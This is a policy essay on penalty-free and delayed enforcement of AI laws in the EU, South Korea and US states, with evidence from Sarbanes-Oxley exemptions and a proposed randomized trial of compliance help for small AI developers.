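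The missing standards were a good reason to delay duties that need measurement, such as accuracy, but a weaker reason to delay duties a firm can begin without a standard, such as keeping records of what a system does or putting a named person in charge of overseeing it. The New York Times article also attributes the slow implementation of the Act to fears about Europe's competitiveness, which finished standards would not have calmed.

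The Union could instead have let the duties take effect in 2026 and suspended the fines, as it had done for general-purpose models. Firms would then have had a legal reason to start complying, and officials could have seen where firms were struggling. But a penalty-free period helps firms learn only if someone visits them and explains the rules, and in much of the Union nobody was ready to do that.

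The final law at least sets fixed dates. The Commission originally proposed starting the duties some months after it decided that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Companies help write the standards, so this would have given them some influence over when the rules began to apply. But the fixed dates are less convincing because they have already moved once.

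The extra time could be useful if the Commission tests its help before the duties start. It has begun doing this with the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain users of high-risk AI, such as public bodies, must consider whom a system might harm. According to Uuk, a draft template is open for comment until January 15, 2027, and the Commission asked organisations to volunteer to test it. The Commission plans to turn the finished template into an automated online tool. That should help organisations with no specialist staff, but it will also make it easier to complete an assessment without thought. Only an inspector who compares the form with the system in use could tell whether this had happened.

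### Unready authorities

Member states had until August 2, 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be the single contact point for their AI supervisors. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service that 高 cites.

This figure counts notifications. One country may have had capable inspectors and forgotten to send its notification, while another may have named an office with no staff. More countries have probably sent theirs since March. But naming a contact point is about the easiest thing the Act asked of governments, and 19 of them were at least seven months late. Hiring people who can examine a credit-scoring model takes longer. In November 2026, national officials were still comparing approaches to market supervision at a meeting of the AI Board, which brings the member states together.

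The amendment may reduce the problem. According to the European Commission, its proposal would centralise oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models in the AI Office, which would leave national authorities with less to do. But it would add to the work of the AI Office, whose AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the New York Times.

The governments missed their deadlines by months, and this became one of the arguments for giving firms more time. The governments faced no penalty comparable to the fines that firms will face for missing the new dates. The amendment also gave the governments sixteen more months to prepare.

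## Phased and cure-period AI laws in South Korea and the United States

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act's duties took effect on January 22, 2026, but fines were suspended for an initial period for nearly every firm it covers. The European Union chose not to take this approach for its high-risk rules.

Firms had thirteen months' notice but few details for most of that time. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, opened draft rules to public comment in November 2025. It published its labelling guideline on January 21, the day before the duties began, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

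### What the Korean Act requires

The Act applies to firms that offer AI products or services, including foreign firms with Korean users. A firm offering generative AI must tell users in advance that the product uses AI and label what the system produces. In a chatbot or game, an on-screen notice is enough. A picture or text that users can download needs either a label that people can see or hear, or a machine-readable mark with a notice in words or sound. Deepfakes need a label that viewers will clearly recognise.

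Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which the Act limits to ten areas, including healthcare, hiring, loan screening, transport and criminal investigation. Before launch, a firm must check whether its product qualifies. A firm that is unsure can ask the ministry for an official answer, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explained in an August 2026 column. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a firm with a high-impact product must prepare a risk management plan, user safeguards, human oversight and records.

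Further safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations if they also use cutting-edge technology and could broadly affect people's fundamental rights. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both these duties and those for high-impact AI.

The penalties are small. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary on the draft rules, put the highest fine at 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry can fine a firm for not telling users about the AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists three other grounds: failing to appoint a Korean representative, which the largest foreign firms must do, defying a corrective order, and refusing an inspection. A hospital-software company with no risk management plan would get an order first, and a fine only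 if it ignored the order.

### A suspension without an end date

For at least a year, the ministry is suspending corrective orders as well as fines. The law firm Shin & Kim describes the suspension as also covering investigations, which the ministry will conduct only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human-rights violations. According to Min, the ministry wrote in documents from September 2025 that suspending fines would have an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

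The period could end as early as January 22, 2027, but the ministry has promised only a minimum length. In July 2026 it was still speaking of a year or more, according to 한's report for the Yonhap news agency, *AI기본법 후속 개정안 시행…한국 AI 산업 시험대* (2026). The ministry is also rewriting the guideline on which systems count as high-impact. 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports that it aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. If the rewrite is late, the ministry will have to either extend the suspension of fines or start fining firms under criteria it is about to replace. Firms can see this, so those with doubtful products have good reason to wait.

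The fines may not change firms' behaviour much once they begin. Suppose a start-up would spend 10 million won a year on labelling and legal checks. By Heyes's formula, a fine of 30 million won makes compliance worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is at least one in three each year. Few regulators outside very small industries catch violators at close to that rate.

Lawsuits may be a stronger threat, and the suspension does not apply to them. 이데일리's *“AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다”…집단소송 대비해야* (2026) reported in November that companies should worry less about the fine than about large damages claims and class actions if a high-impact system harms people. Min expected the main supervision to come from the privacy regulator, which has much stronger powers. But both threats depend on someone noticing harm, and neither gives a firm a reason to label a chatbot.

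### The support desk

The ministry opened a support desk on the day the Act took effect and runs it with an association of software companies. Some of the experts who answer questions helped draft the rules. Firms can ask questions anonymously by telephone or online, and the desk keeps consultations confidential. The Asia Business Daily reported that the desk aims to answer ordinary questions within 72 hours and those that need legal review within 14 days.

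The AI Basic Act help desk took 172 inquiries in its first ten days, Digital Today reported, and 552 in about ten weeks, 290 of them online. Weekly inquiries fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth. Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk* reports that the ministry saw the decline as a sign that companies understood the law better.

By late September the online total had reached 461, with 212 questions about transparency duties and 117 about high-impact status, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Subtracting the ministry's March figures gives a rough picture of how the questions changed:

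| Online questions | January 22 to end of March | April to late September |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 290 | 171 |
| Transparency and labelling | 148 | 64 |
| Whether a system is high-impact | 57 | 60 |
| All topics, per week | about 30 | about 7 |

Questions about labelling dropped from half of the total to a little over a third, while those about high-impact status rose from a fifth to a third. The casebook of common questions that the ministry published at the end of March may explain the shift. A general answer about where to put a label helps many firms, but whether a medical or recruitment tool is high-impact depends on the tool and on criteria that the ministry has not finished.

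The drop in total numbers is harder to interpret. Firms may have stopped asking because they understood their duties, hired lawyers, decided that the law did not apply to them, or noticed that inaction had no consequences. Any new helpline also gets a rush of questions in its first weeks. The ministry could separate these explanations by checking the products of a sample of the firms that asked, but the confidentiality that encourages frank questions makes this awkward, and it is impossible for firms that asked anonymously.

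The desk received 290 online questions in its first ten weeks, about 105 from small and venture firms and about 95 from large companies. Large companies are far fewer, so they must have asked at a much higher rate, even though they could more easily have paid for advice. Firms that have never heard of the Act don't contact the desk at all. The Massachusetts workshops also failed to attract most of the small businesses they were meant for.

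None of these numbers measures what firms are doing. The ministry has published counts of questions but put off the investigations that would show this. It could find out without fining anyone. An official could draw a random sample of Korean chatbots and image generators, use each for ten minutes, and record whether it told users that it uses AI and labelled its output. Repeating this in a year would show whether the guidance period had changed anything. Outsiders cannot see how firms manage the risks of high-impact systems, so the ministry would have to visit the firms to check that.

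### What Korean firms still find unclear

In July, companies were unsure how much AI a work has to contain before it needs a label, and whether it still needs one after a person edits it. 한 reported that by then Naver, Kakao, the main telecoms companies and the AI developer Upstage had set up safety teams and risk management systems and were labelling more of their output. That may be real capacity, but a company that was only preparing its paperwork would also announce new teams and systems. Start-ups, with fewer staff and less money, complained that checking the law before each launch could keep them out of the market.

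Two months later the complaint had become more technical. A firm that prefers an invisible watermark must also tell the user at least once, in words or sound, that AI made the content, which critics said removes most of the reason to use one. A legal expert told 조 that the Act should put the duty on the companies that build the models, because they can insert such marks, rather than on firms that only build services on them. A bill to divide the duty between the two was before a parliamentary committee.

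The complaints 김 reported in November came from a lawyer and a parliamentary researcher, not from firms. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that screens loan applicants with AI it built itself. Kang said the Act's wording leaves room for the bank to argue that it provides loans, not AI, so the Act does not apply to it and it need not tell applicants about the screening. Applicants who don't know that AI scored them can hardly challenge the score. It is also unclear whether setting insurance premiums or making personnel decisions other than hiring counts as high-impact.

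Human involvement in the decision causes the most difficulty. Under the ministry's rules, a system counts as controllable, and therefore not high-impact, if a human intervenes in the final decision. A company could avoid the high-impact class by having an employee approve every score the system produces, without making the decision any safer. Kang argued that classification should depend on how much the score influenced the outcome, and wanted clearer criteria for judging that influence, which the ministry has yet to supply. According to Kang, some companies are instead considering managing doubtful systems as a "medium-risk" group of their own, which is the sort of response a guidance period is supposed to encourage.

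### First violations in American states

American states have mostly chosen between a second chance and an immediate but limited fine:

| Law | Penalties possible from | First violation |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2027 at the earliest | No fine for now, later up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | January 1, 2026 | 60 days to correct it, then $10,000 to $12,000, or far more if it can't be corrected |
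| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million, with no cure period |
| New York State, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 5, 2023 | Up to $500, rising to $1,500 for later violations |

The Texas cure period has no expiry date, unlike those in California's and Connecticut's privacy laws, which have ended. To use it, a company must tell the attorney general in writing that it has fixed the problem, supply documents showing how, and change its internal policies to prevent a repeat. These requirements are a better test than a promise alone. TicketNetwork's repeated claims to have fixed its privacy notice show why the documents matter and why someone has to check them.

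The Texas law's cure period is an odd fit for its main prohibitions, which apply only to companies that act with intent, for example by deploying a system in order to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. The usual argument for a cure period is that honest firms make mistakes, but these violations are deliberate. The law's disclosure duties, which fall on government agencies and healthcare providers, suit a cure period much better. Since a company that corrects a violation within sixty days never appears in court, a lack of lawsuits in Texas would be weak evidence that companies are obeying the law.

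California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect three months later. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days. The attorney general can seek a penalty for the first breach. The maximum is $1 million, a fifteenth of what the EU can impose on a firm of the same size, so the law depends more on publicity than on fines.

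The state can penalise developers for breaking the frameworks they write, so developers help to set their own legal standard, as the employers Edelman studied did. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a penalty by promising little. But outsiders can check whether developers keep their published promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI rejected this reading and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute was over an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI had written. A prompt ruling by the attorney general, even without a fine, would have shown every other developer how precisely it had to write its framework.

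New York's RAISE Act covers similar developers and gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to cut those figures to $1 million and $3 million. The duties begin on January 1, 2027, so companies have a year's notice rather than a year of duties without penalties, and there can be no enforcement record until then. California's duties already apply to most of the same companies, so New York's will require them to build little that is new.

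### Colorado's moving date

Colorado passed the first broad American law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The 2024 version required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. It gave a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation through their own testing and followed a recognised risk management framework. This defence would have rewarded firms for looking for their own mistakes, much as EPA's Audit Policy did.

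Colorado's original AI law never took effect, so nobody learned whether it would work. Governor Jared Polis signed it with a letter asking legislators to revise it before its start date of February 1, 2026, so firms knew from the start that the date and the duties might change. In August 2025 the legislature moved the date to June 30, 2026. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order singled out Colorado's. In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that centers on notices and explanations for the people affected and starts on January 1, 2027.

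Colorado firms that expected a postponement would have been right twice. A company that wrote impact assessments in 2025 spent money preparing for a duty that never took effect, and would have lost nothing by waiting. The assessments may have been useful in themselves, but the delays give firms a reason to put off preparing for the next start date.

### What New York City's hiring law achieved

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for outsiders to have measured compliance. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. They must also notify candidates before using the tool and publish a summary of the audit, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law does not require employers to act on a bad result.

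New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools, took effect on January 1, 2023, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was still writing the detailed rules. The department postponed enforcement to April 15 and then to July 5. The main result of these six months without penalties was a definition of which tools the law covers. Under the final rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition.

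In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents a job applicant should be able to find. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Just under 5 percent of the employers had an audit, but the compliance rate could be higher because employers that use no covered tool don't owe one. If a tenth of the employers used a covered tool, the 18 audits would mean that almost half of those owing an audit complied. If half used one, the rate would be 9 percent. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The Korean rule on human intervention could create the same uncertainty.

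New York City found little non-compliance with Local Law 144 in the two years from July 2023, according to an audit of the law's enforcement that the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published in December 2025. The city department that enforces the law received two complaints in that time, and its review of 32 companies' websites found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real violations, the department missed 16 of them. Some may not have been, and the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which companies the law covered, but the gap is too wide for that to explain most of it.

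The department relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly for this law because an applicant who never received the notice does not know that software rejected her. Applicants who did suspect something had trouble complaining, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's general telephone line, never reached the right department. Employers could therefore expect no visit, few complaints and a small first fine.

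The postponement can't be blamed for all of this. The study and the audit both describe the period after penalties had begun, and no employers faced enforcement from January who could serve as a comparison. During the delay and afterwards, the city had no random check of which employers used such tools. The department could have asked a few hundred employers in the spring of 2023, when no fines were at stake and they had less reason to hide the answer. It would then have known how many audits to expect in July. But even a full set of audits would have measured paperwork, not whether hiring had become fairer.

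### Federal bills

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, Congress was considering three major proposals for frontier AI in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so developers could not release a model first and fix violations later.

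The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for unintended harm that their models' actions cause to third parties. Most of its measures would start eighteen months after it became law. The regulator would need some of that time to hire evaluators, as OSHA needed time to train its inspectors. The delay would help developers less, because a company that needs eight months to prepare could wait ten months before starting. In eighteen months it might also release several generations of models under the old rules. The draft could shorten the wait by letting evaluators in early, without penalties, and starting liability later. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so developers' duties under California and New York law would continue in the meantime.

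## Small AI developers: what help to offer and how to test it

The Korean start-ups that complain about having to check the law before every launch have a point, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, cites European Commission estimates that complying costs hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk AI product. If the cost is €200,000, a company with 1,000 employees pays €200 per employee, and a company with ten pays €20,000 per employee.

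Small firms may also pay more for the same checks. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that large US companies build better systems for checking their own accounts, so their auditors have less to test, while auditors of small companies may have to test more and charge for it. Similarly, a ten-person AI developer probably employs nobody whose job is to test models or read regulations, and hiring one would add a tenth to its staff.

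Regulators are also less likely to notice a small firm. The European Commission knows who the leading model developers are, but national authorities will have to supervise far more firms, many of which they have never heard of. A small developer therefore faces a high cost of complying and a low chance of being caught if it doesn't, as did the small truck carriers that broke the hours rules most often.

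### The audit that small companies never had to buy

The usual response is to give small firms more time, and American accounting law shows what can happen next. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the collapse of Enron and other scandals. Each year, Section 404 requires the managers of every listed company to assess its internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that nobody can both approve a payment and send it. An outside auditor must then test the controls and report on the managers' assessment.

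Companies whose outside investors hold at least $75 million in shares have needed this audit since 2004. For smaller ones, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, postponed section 404 repeatedly between 2003 and 2009. In 2007 its chairman, Christopher Cox, told Congress that costs would fall and that small companies needed no further delay, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox*, but the SEC postponed it again. In July 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the audit, though their managers still had to assess the controls.

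The exemption then grew. In 2012 Congress gave most newly listed companies up to five years without the audit, and in 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposes to exempt all companies with less than $2 billion in publicly held shares and any listed for under five years. That would add another 1,596 companies to the exemption, about 60 percent of those that still need the audit. AFREF (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the wider package would harm investors and raise the cost of capital.

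Exemption saves companies money. An early GAO study found that the smallest companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for the largest, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. GAO's 2025 report examined 98 companies that had outgrown their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay auditors to check their controls in advance. Like the truckers, these companies seem to have prepared shortly before the duty applied to them.

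Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of those companies reported sound controls when they had serious weaknesses. Failing to fix the weaknesses lowered their operating performance by $719 million. Investors also learned of the problems late, which delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

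The two costs should not be added together, because the delayed fall in share prices mostly shifted a loss onto whoever bought the shares while they were overpriced, whereas the $719 million is money the companies failed to earn. The $719 million alone is almost twice the saving. That figure is uncertain, though, because Ge and colleagues had to estimate how many companies had misreported, as no auditor had examined these controls.

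Later evidence is more favorable to exemptions. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (Whited, 2024) found that companies' controls and accounts got no worse after the SEC exempted low-revenue companies from the audit in 2020. One of its measures was the number of weaknesses that companies reported, which is a poor measure when no auditor is checking, but errors in the accounts did not increase either. This study and the earlier one may both be right, because many of the companies exempted in 2020 had already been audited and had built their controls, while most of those in the earlier study had never had to. The SEC makes a similar argument about the companies it now wants to exempt, saying that their recent audits should make any decline gradual. If this explanation is correct, a few years under the full duty can build capacity that lasts after the duty ends,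 which a company cannot gain if its duty is delayed from the first day.

Young companies may be the main concern. Between 2014 and 2016, long-listed small companies without the audit corrected serious errors in their accounts about as often as mid-sized companies with it (2.5 and 2.7 percent a year). The rate was 4 percent for newly listed growth companies, which were also exempt. Young firms would probably make more mistakes than older ones even with an auditor. Audits also miss many problems. In a study that GAO cites, auditors had approved the controls of 66 percent of the companies that later had to correct their accounts.

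The delay became permanent partly because small companies had spent nothing on the audit, so they still faced the whole start-up cost and the argument for another delay was as strong as it had been the first time. Each exempt company also saw its own saving every year, while the losses fell on the shareholders of a minority of companies, and many of those shareholders didn't know about them. Regulators simplified the audit in 2007 and costs fell, but the delay still became permanent. In 2011 the SEC's staff recommended keeping the audit requirement for companies with $75 million to $250 million in publicly held shares, but the 2020 change exempted many of those as well. In 2024, fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies chose to buy the audit.

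### What Europe offers small developers

The European Union has delayed its high-risk rules for firms of every size, but it also gives small firms special terms. The amendment that delayed the rules, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends many of these terms to "small mid-caps", which ACT describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. Eligible firms may describe their product on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and outside assessors must accept. They may also scale their quality management system to their size, as long as it is rigorous enough to keep the product compliant.

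The most intensive help available is the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Each member state had to have one by August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to August 2027. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were building one and sixteen had not announced any plans, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026). Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the country's AI agency used the experience to write guidelines for everyone else. Germany has a pilot project that simulates a sandbox, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

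Lighter help reaches more firms. The European Commission opened its help desk and an online guide to the AI Act in October 2025 (*Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025). The EU also co-funds facilities where firms can test AI for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities in realistic conditions.

Small firms also face lower fines, and ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* lists capped fines among the amendment's concessions. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of turnover for a large company, as it is for a model developer, but the lower of the two for a small firm. A start-up with €2 million in turnover therefore risks at most €60,000, less than a third of the €200,000 that compliance costs in the example above. Even if inspectors were certain to catch it, the fine alone would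 not make compliance worthwhile. Authorities can also take a product off the market, which is a stronger threat because it could put a company with only one product out of business.

The help leaves out many of the firms that might need it most. The amendment lets the AI Office set up an EU-wide sandbox and gives small firms priority access. But the sandbox is only for systems the AI Office supervises, which are mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox, if its country has one.

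ACT also complains that the rules for general-purpose models became no easier for its members, and that there are too few approved assessors for the number of high-risk products that will need one. It had asked for more templates and practical tools but got mostly changes to the legal text. ACT lobbies for small firms and could be expected to want more, but these complaints are specific and easy to check. It says less about developers who do not know the Act applies to them. Those developers will not join a trade association's campaign or apply to a sandbox, just as their Korean counterparts do not contact the support desk.

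### Duties that depend on someone else's model

Most small developers build on a model that another company trained. Help from a regulator can improve only what the small firm controls:

| Duty | What the small firm can do with help | What it needs from the model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Describe its own product, data and intended users | The model's known limitations and failures |
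| Testing | Run shared tests on the finished product | Access for deeper tests, and notice when the model changes |
| Incident reporting | Log complaints and faults and report serious ones | A correction, if the fault lies in the model |
| Preventing dangerous output | Add filters and limit who can use the product | Training that makes the model refuse |

In a few weeks, a consultant could teach a five-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants to test it for name bias. The company would send the software pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and record any difference in the scores. If the scores differ, the company can hide names from the model or change the model's instructions. It cannot retrain the model, which another company made, and may not know what data produced the bias. The maker might also update the model the following month,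 and then the company would have to test everything again.

Under European law, a firm that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over legal responsibility for it. The original supplier must then give the firm technical documents, disclose known limitations and provide access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by stating clearly that its system is not to be used for high-risk purposes, which a large supplier can do with one sentence in its terms of use. A separate rule requires the maker of a high-risk product to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and tools about what information and access they will provide. A five-person company will probably have little say over the terms.

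A regulator could collect the information from the model's maker once and pass it on to every firm that builds on the model. It could also publish standard terms for the written agreements, so that small firms don't each have to negotiate alone. These steps would do more than extra consulting for the small firm, which would not solve the problem.

### A trial of intensive help

The number of sandbox places or help-desk calls measures activity, not safety. Even the favourable studies Marcelin cites of earlier financial technology sandboxes found less legal uncertainty and more venture investment, neither of which shows that customers were safer. A regulator could run a trial to test whether help for AI developers works during the guidance-first phase, while it has a reason to offer help and few firms have yet received any.

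The regulator would invite small developers to apply for several months of free consulting, then draw lots to decide which half of the applicants gets help now and which half waits a year. The waiting half serves as the control group, as in EPA's trial with body shops. The consultants would work on routines rather than documents. They might build safety tests into each firm's release process, set up a log of faults, and train at least two people to run both, in case one leaves.

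At the end of the year, testers who do not know which firms have had help would test every product directly, signing up as ordinary customers where they can. They would send paired applications to a recruitment tool, or ask a chatbot in several disguised ways for something it should refuse. They could also report a serious fault to the firm's complaints address and see whether anybody fixes it. The regulator has to define a pass before the trial starts. The testers' questions must also differ from the consultants', or firms could pass by fixing only the examples they had practised on.

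Suppose 40 percent of products would pass without help and the regulator wants to be able to detect a rise to 60 percent. It uses the 5 percent significance level and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. With half of all products passing on average across the two groups, the number of firms needed in each is

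(1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

So the trial needs 194 firms in all. If a fifth are likely to close or drop out within the year, which is plausible for start-ups, it should begin with about 122 in each group. If help cost €15,000 a firm, a figure invented for illustration, helping all 194 would cost about €2.9 million.

Spain's sandbox, with 12 systems, is far too small to test whether help works. If the authority had helped six systems chosen at random, and all six had passed but only two of the others had, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time. A small country may not have 194 suitable developers, so several would have to run the trial together, assigning help at random within each country.

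If the regulator drew lots before offering the help, some of the chosen firms would turn it down and dilute the result. In the Mexican consulting trial, about half of the firms accepted. At that rate, a 20-point gain among the firms that took the help would raise the whole group's pass rate by only 10 points, and the trial would need about 388 firms per group. At the 15 percent attendance of the Massachusetts workshops, it would need more than 4,000 per group.

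The regulator can avoid this by drawing lots among firms that have already accepted help. To learn about firms that never apply, it could quietly test a random sample of products from app stores and business directories. That would also check the assumed share of products that pass before any help is given. If 85 percent already passed, the money would be better spent on finding the other 15 percent.

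A third group of 97 firms could receive only a letter announcing that the regulator will test their products within the year. If the letter worked as well as months of consulting, it would be much cheaper, though its effect might fade if the tests never came. This design makes it harder to measure whether gains last, because no comparison group remains once the second group has received its help. The regulator would have to either delay the second group's help for two years or compare the first group with its own earlier results.

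### Whether to exempt firms by size

Many small firms would rather be exempt from the rules than get a consultant's help in following them, and the case for exempting them is reasonable. Fixed compliance costs could drive small developers out and leave the market to the largest companies. Some studies of exempt American companies found that they put the savings into research. Most small AI products could do little harm, and a regulator with few staff may prevent more harm by concentrating on a handful of large firms.

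In the stock market, a company's size is a good guide to how much harm it could do. The companies that the SEC's proposal would leave without an audit make up 81 percent of listed companies but only 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares. If one of them has false accounts, its investors can lose roughly what they put in, so the damage is limited. The SEC's threshold may still be too high, but it is at least based on how much investors could lose.

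The harm an AI developer's product could do depends on the model, not on how many people the developer employs. A company of five can download a capable model, strip out the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and sell access to anyone with a credit card. Its small headcount and revenue don't limit how many people use the product or the worst thing they could do with it.

European legislators accepted this argument for one kind of harm. Their ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent has no size threshold. A two-person firm could run such an app, so exempting small firms would have defeated the ban. It covers products designed to make these images, as well as products that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them and lack adequate safeguards. Developers who release their models for anyone to download also need safeguards, although what counts as reasonable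 depends on how they distribute the model.

Size thresholds also affect how firms behave. The SEC notes that studies have found unusually many companies just below thresholds that trigger extra disclosure. An AI developer could stay under a staff limit by hiring contractors, without making its product any safer.

An exemption based on what a product can do would avoid both problems, but it is harder to run. A regulator can count employees from a tax return, but someone has to judge risk, and in New York City and South Korea the firms themselves first judge whether the strict rules apply to them. A workable compromise is to reduce paperwork for small firms while holding their products to the same standard. The European amendment comes close to this by letting a small firm scale down its quality management but not the level of protection. Under this compromise, the developer of a simple scheduling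 assistant would fill in a short form, while a developer of the same size offering a powerful model with its safeguards removed would have to pass the same tests as a large company.

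## Large AI developers: what a penalty-free period adds

A large developer can afford the testers, lawyers and security engineers that a ten-person company lacks. If it still falls short of a safety duty, either nobody yet knows how to do what the duty requires, or the company has reasons to put its money and staff elsewhere. A penalty-free period can help with the first problem but not the second.

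The past three years offer a rough way to tell safety capacity from cosmetic compliance. Between July 2023 and January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect, the leading companies made a series of public safety promises that carried no penalties of their own. That period resembles a long guidance-first phase, though nobody planned it as one.

### How companies scored on their own promises

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers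 independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but a lack of money is unlikely to explain its score. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

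Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 percent; the individual scores average 17.) A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public account, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about its security. The highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-made images and sound, overstates what companies did, because half of them made no models that generate images or sound and got the points automatically. The White House also had not set up a way to check on the companies, so nobody knows how much they did that they would not have done anyway.

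At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a stronger promise. According to the law firm Freshfields, they agreed to publish the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that twelve of the twenty had published a safety framework. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral, although the companies had promised to publish by early 2025.

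Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria that they drew from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18. Low scores are unsurprising against such a standard. A more useful figure is what a company would score if it copied the best version of each practice from any of the twelve frameworks:

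| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as risk officers and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, such as security and safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, such as setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

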